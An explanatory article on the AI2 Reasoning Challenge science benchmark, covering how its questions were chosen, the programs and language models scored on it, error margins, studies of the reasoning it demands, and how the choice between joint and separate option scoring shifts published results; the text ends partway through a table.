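# The ARC grade-school science benchmark: what it measures in language models, and how results vary across languages

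## What is ARC, and how were its questions chosen?

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, is a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) published it in 2018 as a test for programs that answer questions, and researchers still use it to compare language models. The founding paper, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), describes how AI2 assembled and sorted the questions. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, is a different test with the same initials. He later renamed it ARC-AGI to avoid confusion (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

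A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise text. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as standardised tests of AI systems "on a fixed set of tasks". ARC fits this definition because every model gets the same questions and an answer key determines which answers are right. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model gets right. A program that guesses at random among four options will be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 30% on ARC is only slightly better than chance.

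### The contest before ARC

Before ARC, AI2 ran the Allen AI Science Challenge on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from October 2015 to February 2016. Programs answered eighth-grade science questions with four options each. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and that the best program answered 59.31% of the questions correctly. A plain keyword search over Wikipedia reached 40.7%. All three winners got most of their points from more elaborate kinds of search. They gathered large collections of text, searched them for passages resembling the question and each option, and fed the quality of the match into a statistical model that chose an answer. The overall winner, Chaim Linhart, estimated that his search features alone could reach 55%.

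The ranking was a poor measure of whether machines can reason about science, because a team could climb it by improving its search, and the questions that search could not answer hardly affected the order. Clark and colleagues say they built ARC differently because scores on ordinary exam questions "become dominated by the performance of simple algorithms".

*The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014) argued that examiners write questions to probe what is hard for people, which is very different from what is hard for machines. A fact that many thirteen-year-olds forget may be trivial for a program with a search engine to find. Davis also worried that exams never check what is obvious to every person, even though nobody can assume that a program knows it.

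AI2 used existing exam questions and classed as hard those that two simple programs both answered incorrectly. This keeps questions that a search engine can answer out of the hard set. But filtering can't add questions, so ARC, like the exams, leaves largely untested whatever examiners take for granted about their pupils.

### Where the questions come from

Clark and colleagues list 21 sources for ARC's questions. Most are US state exams, such as those of Massachusetts (632 questions) and New York (525), and 211 questions come from TIMSS, an international assessment of pupils. The largest source, an anonymous partner that AI2 calls "Mercury", supplied 5,128 questions, about two-thirds of the total. About 43% of ARC's questions had already appeared in the Kaggle contest. AI2 had licensed the contest's questions from test providers and could release only some of them.

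All the questions are in English, and none depends on a diagram. Nearly all have four options, though a few have three or five. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ai2_arc"* includes a sample question in which the oaks in a park produce more acorns than usual, and a year later there are more chipmunks. The pupil has to choose the best explanation, which is that food sources increased. The wrong options, or distractors, attribute the change to shade, oxygen or water. AI2 (2018) distributes each question as a short record containing an identifier, the question text, the lettered options and the letter of the right answer.

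AI2 sorted the questions into a Challenge Set and an Easy Set, and divided each into three parts: one for training a program, one for adjusting it, and one for measuring its final score.

| | Challenge Set | Easy Set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,119 | 2,251 | 3,370 |
| Development | 299 | 570 | 869 |
| Test | 1,172 | 2,376 | 3,548 |
| All | 2,590 | 5,197 | 7,787 |

The questions run from third to ninth grade, which Clark and colleagues equate with ages 8 to 13, and two-fifths of them are for eighth grade. A question's grade hardly predicts which set it is in. The Challenge Set contains 35% of the third-grade questions and 34% of the ninth-grade ones. The share is lowest in fourth grade (28%) and highest in seventh (40%), but it doesn't rise steadily between them. This is about what we would expect from Davis's argument.

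### The two programs that sort the questions

AI2 put a question in the Challenge Set if two programs both got it wrong, and in the Easy Set if either got it right. One program, a retrieval solver, searches for text, and the other, a co-occurrence solver, counts how often words appear near each other. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier, larger AI2 system that included both programs and scored 71.3% on six years of New York fourth-grade science exams it had not seen. For ARC, both programs used the same corpus of web text, which has about 50 billion words and punctuation marks.

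The retrieval solver is based on the assumption that a sentence somewhere on the web states the answer outright. It joins the question to the first option and uses the combined text as a search engine query. It then takes the top-ranked sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and at least one with the option (ignoring words such as "the" and "of"). The search engine's score for that sentence becomes the option's score. The solver repeats this for the other options and picks the option with the highest score.

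The co-occurrence solver does not look for any one sentence. It uses a measure called pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which for two words or short phrases x and y is

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y appear together within a window of ten words, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities that each appears at all. Two unrelated words would appear together by chance with probability p(x)p(y), and the fraction compares p(x, y) with this chance probability. PMI is zero when the two are equal, positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they do so less often.

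For example, suppose "barometer" appears in one window out of 100,000 and "pressure" in one out of 1,000. By chance, they would appear together in one window out of 100 million. If they actually appear together in one out of 500,000, the ratio is 200 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is about 5.3. Suppose also that "humidity" appears in one window out of 10,000, and together with "barometer" in one out of 50 million. The ratio is then 20 and the PMI is about 3.0. "Barometer" appears with both words more often than expected by chance, but its association with "pressure" is stronger.

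The solver splits the question and each answer option into single words, runs of two or three words, and pairs of words with a gap between them. For each option, it averages the PMI of every piece of the question with every piece of the option. It chooses the option with the highest average.

Both programs correctly answer an Easy Set question that asks which property of air a barometer measures: speed, pressure, humidity or temperature. The retrieval solver finds several sentences that nearly state the answer, including "A barometer measures the pressure of air molecules." The co-occurrence solver finds that "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often, as do "air" and "pressure". Either program's success alone would have kept the question out of the Challenge Set.

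Both solvers fail on the question "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are lustre, mass, weight and hardness, and the answer is lustre, the way a surface shines. A child can find it by elimination, since mass and weight call for a scale and hardness for a scratch test. The retrieval solver fails because the corpus has no sentence stating that you can tell a material's lustre by looking at it. The co-occurrence solver fails because texts that mention minerals mention mass and hardness unusually often, which gives these wrong options high averages. Clark and colleagues class the question as one that takes several steps of reasoning, the kind they wanted the filter to catch.

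They also concede that the filter only approximates their idea of a hard question. Some questions are probably in the Easy Set only because a solver guessed correctly. Ties aside, a solver always picks an answer, so when neither solver has useful evidence, each still has about one chance in four of being right. If the two guesses are independent, there is a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) that at least one is right, which puts the question in the Easy Set.

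The choice of solvers also affected which questions entered the Challenge Set. Only 20% of the New York questions are in it, compared with 34% of Mercury's. This may be partly because AI2 had used both solvers on New York exams before.

### What the programs of 2018 scored

Along with the questions, AI2 released the ARC Corpus, 14 million sentences that it gathered mostly by running queries on 80 school science topics through a search engine. Clark and colleagues tested a range of question-answering systems, including several neural networks they had adapted from other tasks. DecompAttn was designed to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and BiDAF to find the answer to a question in a given paragraph. Both were close to the best of their day at those tasks.

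| System | How it picks an option | Challenge test set (%) | Easy test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval solver, original corpus | Searches for a matching sentence | 1.02 | 74.48 |
| Co-occurrence solver | Averages PMI | 2.03 | 77.82 |
| Retrieval solver, ARC Corpus | Searches for a matching sentence | 20.26 | 62.55 |
| TupleInference | Matches the question to facts extracted from retrieved sentences | 23.83 | 60.81 |
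| DecompAttn | Judges whether a retrieved sentence implies the option | 24.34 | 58.27 |
| Random guessing | Treats all options alike | 25.02 | 25.02 |
| DGEM-OpenIE | As DGEM, without proprietary software | 26.41 | 57.45 |
| BiDAF | Extracts an answer from retrieved sentences | 26.54 | 50.11 |
| TableILP | Reasons over tables of science facts | 26.97 | 36.15 |
| DGEM | As DecompAttn, with a structured form of the option | 27.11 | 58.97 |

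The scores of 1% and 2% at the top follow from the definition. The Challenge Set consists of questions that these two programs got wrong, so they would score zero on it if it were not for ties. A system that rates several options equally gets partial credit if the right answer is among them: half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie. (The same rule gives random guessing its 25.02%, which is slightly above a quarter because not every question has four options.) The definition also inflates the two solvers' scores on the Easy Set, where at least one of them got each question right. On the two test sets combined, which is a fairer measure of their ability, the retrieval solver scores about 50% and the co-occurrence solver about 53%, so without the sorting, ARC would have been another exam on which a program could get half the marks by matching words.

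The other systems scored between 20% and 27% on the Challenge Set. On the Easy Set, they all scored between 50% and 63% except TableILP, whose tables covered too little science.

The Challenge scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen, not just how hard they are. Nearly all of these systems began with a keyword search for relevant sentences, and a keyword search had already failed on every question in the set. As Clark and colleagues point out, such a search favours sentences that closely resemble the question and misses those that explain the answer only in combination. Yet they estimate, from an informal sample, that the ARC Corpus mentions something relevant to about 95% of the Challenge questions. One question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. Few sentences in the corpus link the two directly, but some describe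 competition as a threat to a species, and others describe how a threat sets off the response. A program has to find and combine one of each.

### How much of a score is luck

DGEM's 27.11% is two points above random guessing, or about 25 questions out of 1,172. Whether that means anything depends on how far a score can move by luck alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The score is then an estimate of the accuracy that the model would reach on the whole supply. For a model that gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is

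margin = 1.96 × sqrt( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate in about 95 samples out of 100. At chance level on the Challenge test set, p is 0.25 and n is 1,172, so the standard error is √(0.1875/1,172), or 0.01265. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.0248, or about 2.5 percentage points, the same figure that Clark and colleagues report.

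Scores between roughly 22.5% and 27.5% are therefore hard to tell apart from guessing, and DGEM's score is in that range. The retrieval solver with the ARC Corpus scored 20.26%, which is below it. A program that does reliably worse than guessing must be using some signal that favors wrong answers. Clark and colleagues suspect that distractors which matched sentences in the original corpus also matched sentences in the new one.

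The margin of error depends on the score and the number of questions. On the Challenge test set, it is 2.9 points for a model at 50% and 1.7 points for a model at 90%. Many evaluations use only a sample of the questions, which widens the margin. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports 90.6% for Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, on 500 Challenge questions, with a 95% interval from 87.7% to 92.9%.

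Comparing two models takes more care because both scores have error. If two models score near 60% on the Challenge test set, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4 points when their scores are treated as unrelated. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because models tend to miss the same questions and much of the chance variation then cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 2.8 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance.

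The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is not true when a test contains the same question in several languages. A model that can solve a problem in English will often solve it in German too, so ten translations of one question provide much less information than ten separate questions. Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark with 2,500 questions made from 250 problems. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.86 points, which rose to 1.62 when he accounted for the repetition.

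## What knowledge and reasoning do the questions demand?

AI2 chose ARC's Challenge questions by whether two programs failed on them, not by how much reasoning they take, although it called ARC a reasoning challenge. To get an idea of what the questions require, Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 Challenge questions twice, once by the knowledge a solver needs and once by how the solver has to use it. They warn that the sorting is subjective, since they had to judge each question's main difficulty. They gave an example of each type but no definitions, which makes the exercise hard to repeat.

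Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, wrote the missing definitions. Ten annotators then used them to label 192 Challenge questions, with at least three annotators per question. The types are largely those Clark and colleagues proposed, but Boratko and colleagues dropped one knowledge type, structure (for example, a question about the features of Earth's mantle), because they thought it was too rare.

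| Knowledge type | What a solver needs to know | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | A fact about something, short of its full definition | Which element makes up most of the air? | 78 |
| Causes and processes | The order of two or more linked events | What is the first step in forming sedimentary rock? | 39 |
| Experiments | How scientists work | How do scientists stay objective during experiments? | 25 |
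| Definition | The meaning of a term | What is the name for a worldwide rise in temperature? | 24 |
| Purpose | What something is for | What is the main function of the circulatory system? | 21 |
| Algebraic | How to do a calculation | What is the resistance of a device that uses 3 amps at 24 volts? | 6 |
| Physical model | How things behave in space | What happens when cold air meets warm, moist air? | 6 |

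| Reasoning type | What a solver has to do | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question logic | Work from the options, without which the question makes no sense | Which item does not come from a material grown in nature? | 63 |
| Linguistic matching | Match a known fact to the wording of the question | Which of these best describes a mineral? | 38 |
| Hypothetical | Apply facts to an imagined situation | If the Sun were larger, what else would have to change for life on Earth? | 27 |
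| Explanation | Draw the answer from a single fact | Why can steam cook food? | 25 |
| Multi-step | Combine at least two separate facts | Which property of a mineral can you tell by looking? | 19 |
| Comparison | Compare things on some scale | What does a red star have more of than the Sun? | 11 |
| Algebraic | Calculate | The resistance question above | 8 |
| Physical model | Picture a situation in space | Where will a pavement feel hottest on a clear day? | 7 |
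| Analogy | See that two things work alike | Which body system resembles the messenger molecules in a cell? | 1 |

The last column counts each question under its main label. Annotators could give a question several labels in order of importance, and Boratko and colleagues merged these lists with a voting rule that picks the order closest to everyone's. (The counts add up to 199, slightly more than the 192 questions in their agreement figures.)

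About half of the questions call mainly for a basic fact or a definition, and only 19 have multi-step reasoning as their main label. More questions than that probably need several facts, because annotators were instructed to rank any other applicable reasoning type above linguistic matching and multi-step reasoning. For example, a question about a larger Sun may well take two facts, but it counts as hypothetical.

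### How far the annotators agreed

All the annotators of a question chose the same main knowledge label for 64 of the 192 questions, and a majority did so for 158. For the main reasoning label, the numbers were 27 and 138. Annotators disagreed especially often about multi-step reasoning. At least one annotator chose it as the main label for 45 questions, but a majority did so for only 6, and the choice was never unanimous.

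Some of this agreement is luck. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement among several people, corrects for that:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of annotator pairs that agreed, and C is the share that would agree by chance, given how common each label is. Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Boratko and colleagues report a kappa of 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning, and conclude that the annotators did not agree on reasoning beyond chance.

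The reported kappa for reasoning can't be right, because it is below −0.23, which is roughly what the label frequencies in the table would give if no two annotators had ever agreed. With three annotators per question, the counts of full and majority agreement imply observed agreement of about 0.333 and chance agreement of about 0.186, which gives a kappa of 0.18. The same calculation for knowledge gives 0.34, which matches the reported value. So the annotators agreed on reasoning more often than by chance, but the agreement was weak.

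### Recalling a fact or combining several

One reason for the disagreement is that the number of steps depends on what the solver already knows. Boratko and colleagues give the example of a question about how giant redwoods change energy, where the answer is that they turn solar energy into chemical energy. A solver who finds a sentence saying this about trees only has to match it to the right option. If the sentence is about plants instead, the solver also needs to know that trees are plants, which makes two steps.

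The same is true of a question that Clark and colleagues discuss, which asks what happens to the mass and weight of a rocket that has escaped Earth's gravitational pull. The answer is that the mass stays the same while the weight changes. One pupil might remember from class that things in space keep their mass but not their weight. Another, who knows only that mass is the amount of matter in an object and that weight is the pull of gravity on it, has to work out that leaving Earth changes the pull and not the matter. Both pupils choose the same letter, so we can't tell from the score which of them reasoned.

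The ARC Corpus doesn't mention the rocket, but it includes a sentence saying that a trip to the Moon would change your weight and not your mass. Language models train on far more text than the ARC Corpus contains, and the general rule probably appears many times in their training data. So a question that took a program several steps in 2018 may take a current model only one.

Other questions are harder to answer from one remembered sentence. One asks what distinguishes fungi from other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The answer is that fungi absorb their nutrients. The solver has to know both this fact and that animals, which are also eukaryotes, take in food differently. The solver also has to know that being single-celled doesn't set fungi apart, because many are multicellular.

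Boratko and colleagues also tested how much of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant facts. They used DrQA, a program that picks an answer out of a passage, on 47 questions. It got 7 right when the passage came from an ordinary search on the question and its options, and 27 right (57%) when the passage consisted of sentences that annotators had marked as relevant.

The questions still need reasoning, some of which the annotators had already done. They could write their own search queries and check which option was correct. To write the query "metals are solid at room temperatures", one of them had to know which fact would settle the question.

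### Are the Challenge questions harder?

The Challenge and Easy questions come from about the same grades. Eighth grade accounts for 41.4% of the Challenge questions and 41.2% of the Easy ones, and the average grades are 6.75 and 6.65 respectively. But grade is a crude measure of difficulty because, as Clark and colleagues point out, every grade has a mixture of easy and difficult questions.

The results of the 2018 programs don't suggest that reasoning was the main obstacle either. Boratko and colleagues ran six systems on their questions. On the 78 that mainly required basic facts, the systems scored 19% to 30%, hardly better than their overall scores of 18% to 27%.

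Still, language models get more of the Challenge questions wrong. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) tested 14 models on both sets. When the models answered immediately, they averaged 92.8% on the Easy Set and 85.4% on the Challenge Set. The filter therefore picked out questions that are also harder for language models, even though these models work very differently from the two programs. The questions might be harder because they need longer reasoning or rarer facts, or because their wrong options are more tempting.

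### Does writing out the reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason in writing before it answers, is one way to test how much reasoning the questions demand. It should help a lot when a question takes many steps, but there is little to write down when the answer depends on one remembered fact.

Sprague and colleagues asked each model to answer immediately in one run and to think step by step in another. Thinking step by step raised the average Challenge score from 85.4% to 87.8% and the average Easy score from 92.8% to 93.6%. GPT-4o mini (82.6% to 93.3%) and Qwen 2 7B (75.3% to 83.9%) account for more than half of the Challenge gain, and the median gain was 1.4 points. The scores appear to come from the 299 development questions, so a change of a point or two in one model means little.

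The gains from written reasoning on ARC are small even after allowing for how little room a model at 85% has to improve. Written reasoning removed about 17% of the errors on the Challenge Set and 11% on the Easy Set. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it removed 77%, and the average score rose from 32.1% to 84.4%.

More recent results are similar for most models. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and step-by-step prompts on 16 models. The table shows results for six of them and, for comparison, their scores on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

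| Model | ARC Challenge, direct (%) | ARC Challenge, written reasoning (%) | MathQA, direct (%) | MathQA, written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.9 | 94.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 91.0 | 92.2 | 46.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 85.1 | 54.2 | 69.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 75.8 | 85.7 | 33.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.0 | 87.7 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 69.5 | 47.0 | 20.1 | 23.3 |

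Reasoning in writing raised Gemma-3-27B's score by 39 points on MathQA but only about one on ARC. GPT-OSS-20B gained more on ARC's Challenge Set, probably just because it responds badly to the direct prompt. It gained even more on the Easy Set (from 63.7% to 83.3%) and almost 30 points on SciQ, a set of science questions that Wang and colleagues class as mainly testing knowledge. Gemma-7B, an older model, got worse on most of the tests when it reasoned in writing, so its fall on ARC is weak evidence about what the questions demand.

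Another problem is that a model may reason in writing when nobody asks it to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. The researchers forced a direct answer by writing its opening words for the model and stopping it after at most 16 more tokens (word pieces). On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with written reasoning than when asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one.

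Ariel and colleagues show a version of Qwen3-30B writing out its working on a mathematics question after being told to give only the final answer. They didn't test ARC, but the same problem probably affects some of the scores above. In the results of Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B gained nothing from being asked to show its working on MathQA, where most models gained a great deal, so its lack of a gain on ARC is weak evidence. The results of Sprague and colleagues are more reliable here, because their models' direct answers began on average within the first 60 characters, which left little room for working.

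Researchers still disagree about whether ARC tests knowledge or reasoning. Sprague and colleagues classify it as a knowledge test, while Wang and colleagues classify it as a reasoning test. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models and uses the Challenge Set to measure reasoning, with separate tests for mathematics and general knowledge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes ARC as designed to require multi-step inference. AI2 did intend this, but models gain little from writing out their reasoning, which suggests that most of the questions don't need long chains of steps.

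The questions may still need short chains of reasoning. A language model does a lot of computation before it produces the first word of an answer, and it may combine two facts during that computation without writing either down. Sprague and colleagues think written steps help mainly when a model has to carry out calculations and keep track of the results, and add little when the steps are simple, even if there are several. ARC requires few calculations, and the annotators labeled only 8 of the 199 questions as mainly algebraic.

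## Why does showing all the options together change the score?

Evaluators can put an ARC question to a language model in two ways. In joint presentation, the prompt contains the question and all the lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. In separate scoring, the evaluation software attaches the options to the question one at a time, measures the probability the model assigns to each, and counts the most probable as the model's answer. On the Challenge Set, the same model can score more than 30 points higher with joint presentation, about ten times the margin of error for a score near 50%.

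### The two prompts

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, lay down exact prompts for both methods as part of a standard for evaluating language models. For an invented question in the style of ARC, the joint prompt would be:

```
Question: Where does moonlight come from?
 A. Earth
 B. reflected sunshine
 C. the light of the stars in the sky
 D. volcanoes
Answer:
```

The software then checks which of the four letters the model gives the highest probability as the next token. Each letter in the list has a space before it because the letter in the answer also comes after a space, and many models treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens.

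For separate scoring, the prompt leaves the options out:

```
Question: Where does moonlight come from?
Answer:
```

The software adds "Earth" after "Answer:", records the probability the model assigns to it, and does the same for the other three options. Under either method, OLMES puts five solved examples in the same format before the question.

A model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. The probability of a whole option is the product of these probabilities or, in logarithms, their sum:

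log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | q, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Here q is the prompt, and a₁ to aₘ are the tokens of option a.

Gu and colleagues trace the practice of scoring each option separately to OpenAI's 2020 tests of GPT-3, in which the model did much better this way than with lettered options.

### Three rules that can pick three different options

When the options are shown together, every answer is a single letter, whereas options scored separately can differ in length. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that this favours short options, because each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one. (EleutherAI is a research group whose evaluation software many developers use.) The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the number of tokens or characters in the option.

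*Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes a different problem, caused by unusual wording. A model whose top answer is the Sun divides its probability among "sunlight", "the Sun", "light from the Sun" and many other wordings, which leaves little for "reflected sunshine", the wording on the list. The paper's solution is to measure how much the question raises an option's probability, compared with a short prompt without the question. In OLMES, the short prompt is just "Answer:".

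The three rules are:

- raw sum: log P(a | q)
- length normalisation: log P(a | q) / length of a
- normalisation by the option's probability without the question: log [ P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:") ]

The last of these is PMI, as in AI2's co-occurrence solver, but between the question and a whole option instead of between two words.

The table applies the rules to the moonlight question, using invented log-probabilities and token counts.

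| Option | Tokens | Raw sum | Sum per token | Log-probability without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earth | 1 | **−4.0** | −4.0 | −7.0 | 3.0 |
| B. reflected sunshine | 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −16.5 | **9.0** |
| C. the light of the stars in the sky | 8 | −12.0 | **−1.5** | −17.0 | 5.0 |
| D. volcanoes | 2 | −9.0 | −4.5 | −11.0 | 2.0 |

The raw sum picks "Earth", which is only one token long. Length normalisation picks the stars, because that option's common words are easy to predict from one another. Dividing by characters gives the same result. Only PMI picks the right answer, "reflected sunshine". The model would hardly ever write that phrase unprompted, but the question makes it about 8,100 times more probable, compared with about 150 times for the stars.

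PMI doesn't always do best on real questions. Gu and colleagues tried all the rules on 15 base models, which are models trained only to predict text, and got these average scores:

| | Raw sum (%) | Per token (%) | Per character (%) | PMI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Set | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Easy Set | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 |

PMI was the best rule on the Challenge Set for ten of the 15 models, but it was by far the worst on the Easy Set. Gu and colleagues think it helps on the Challenge Set because the answers there tend to contain unexpected words. OLMES therefore uses PMI for the Challenge Set and normalizes by character count for the Easy Set. The scoring rule also affects how much harder the Challenge Set looks. For the same models and questions, the gap between the two sets is 33 points with the raw sum and 21 with PMI.

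### Questions that need the other options

The choice between separate scoring and joint presentation matters much more than the choice of rule. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) showed this for ARC. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 64% of the Challenge questions right with separate scoring and 93% with joint presentation. Scores on the Easy Set rose much less, so the gap between the two sets shrank, by a factor of up to six for the models compared.

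Part of Borchmann's explanation is that some questions make little sense without the other options. In one example, the task is to pick which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and one option is a puppy. The puppy is the right answer if the others are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. With separate scoring, the model can't compare the puppy with the other options. Other questions don't have this problem. If the task is to pick the item that contains only a solution, a model can reject a jar of pickles without the other options.

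Borchmann used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to sort the questions into these two kinds. It classified 31% of the Challenge questions and 21% of the Easy ones as hard to answer one option at a time. These figures are rough, because one of the examples Borchmann gave GPT-4o to follow is inconsistent. He labelled it as unanswerable without the other options, but explained that one can easily check each option by itself. Still, the Challenge figure is close to the 32% of questions that Boratko and colleagues' annotators labelled mainly as "question logic", meaning that the questions make no sense without the options.

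These questions can't account for the whole effect. Even if Llama 3.1 70B could only guess at them with separate scoring (25% correct) and got every one right with joint presentation, its total score would rise by only about 23 points (0.31 × 75). It rose by 29, so at least some of the improvement must come from questions that a model could in principle answer one option at a time.

Joint presentation probably helps with those too, because the model can rule out wrong options and doesn't have to anticipate the wording of the right one. Some evaluators use a hybrid, in which the model sees all the options but the software scores their full text instead of the letters. Gu and colleagues report that the hybrid usually gives scores between those of the other two methods, which suggests that seeing the options explains only part of the difference.

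Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that the effect depends on the kind of test. They tested 22 models on eight benchmarks without giving them any solved examples. On the Challenge Set, the models averaged 77.8% with joint presentation and 41.5% with separate scoring, and on the Easy Set 89.1% and 62.6%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, separate scoring did better, at 70.8% compared with 34.4% for joint presentation. These models learn to continue passages in training, and lettered options interfere with that. When the models were given up to ten solved examples, the differences narrowed but often didn't disappear.

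Lee and colleagues also tried to choose the method question by question. They first wrote grammar rules that assigned a question to separate scoring if an option would complete it as a sentence. Using a program trained on those rules lowered the average Challenge score by 3.5 points, compared with using each model's better method for every question. A program trained on the models' own results raised it by only 0.25 points. So there seems to be little to gain from scoring any Challenge questions separately, even those that look like unfinished sentences, at least for models that can handle answer letters.

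Borchmann concludes that the Challenge Set's apparent difficulty was "primarily an artifact of the evaluation method". This is right about the low scores but goes too far if it means that the two sets are about equally hard. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama 3 70B missed 31.0% of the Challenge questions and 10.4% of the Easy ones when the options were scored separately, and 6.3% and 2.3% when they were presented together. The gap fell from 20.6 percentage points to 4.0, but much of that drop occurred because both scores got close to 100%. Under both methods, the model missed Challenge questions about three times as often as Easy ones. For Mistral 7B, a smaller model, that ratio fell from 3.1 to 2.3.

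### How developers changed method

Developers rarely say which method they used for a published ARC score. To find out, Borchmann ran their models both ways and checked which result came closer to the published one. The table shows eight of the 12 models he tested.

| Model | Published Challenge score (%) | Borchmann, separate (%) | Borchmann, joint (%) | Method he inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
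| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 | Separate |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 | Joint |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7 | 59.9 | 83.3 | Separate |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.7 | 91.8 | Joint |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0 | 60.1 | 84.6 | Separate |
| DeepSeek V2 | 92.4 | 70.3 | 92.2 | Joint |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 | Joint |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 65.8 | 90.0 | Separate |

The inference is strong for nine of the 12 models, whose published scores are within two points of one of his results and at least 14 points from the other. It is less clear for Gemma 2 27B, because its published score is almost six points above his result for separate scoring, though much further from his result for joint scoring.

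Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek all appear to have switched from scoring the options separately to presenting them together between one generation of models and the next. In the published scores, Meta's 70B model improved by 35.5 points from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Borchmann measured a gain of 6.8 points when both models were scored separately on each option and 11.7 when both saw the options together, so about two-thirds or more of the apparent progress comes from the change of method.

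Meta's comparisons within the Llama 3 model card (the document it released with the model) are fair. Published scores collected by Gu and colleagues show that the card also gives new joint scores for the smaller Llama 2 models. Comparing a score from the card with one from elsewhere can mislead readers. For Llama 3 8B, the card gives 78.6% on the Challenge Set with 25 solved examples. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, gave the same model 60.2%, also with 25 solved examples, because it used separate scoring. Llama 2 13B was 11 points behind Llama 3 8B on the card but less than a point behind on the leaderboard.

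The method can also change how models rank. In Borchmann's replication, Qwen 14B had the lowest score of all 12 models with separate scoring but the fifth highest with joint presentation. Qwen 14B may have seen more questions with lettered options in training than the other models did, though the replication didn't test this.

### Models that know the answer but not the letters

Borchmann recommends showing all the options together for ARC and most other multiple-choice tests. This matches what human test-takers see and avoids having to choose a normalisation rule. It also works for models available only through an online service, which often doesn't reveal the probabilities needed to score each option separately. He accepts that the method has drawbacks. For example, the order of the options may affect the answer.

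But many small base models can't use the letters at all. The table shows results for eight of the 15 models that Gu and colleagues tested. Separate scoring uses PMI on the Challenge Set and character count on the Easy Set.

| Model | Challenge, separate (%) | Challenge, joint (%) | Easy, separate (%) | Easy, joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 44.6 | 26.6 | 72.6 | 24.9 |
| OLMo-7B | 46.4 | 27.2 | 78.9 | 27.0 |
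| Falcon-7B | 49.7 | 27.2 | 80.6 | 25.3 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 51.2 | 66.9 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.2 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2 | 67.3 | 85.9 | 85.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6 | 78.6 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0 | 93.7 | 89.6 | 97.7 |

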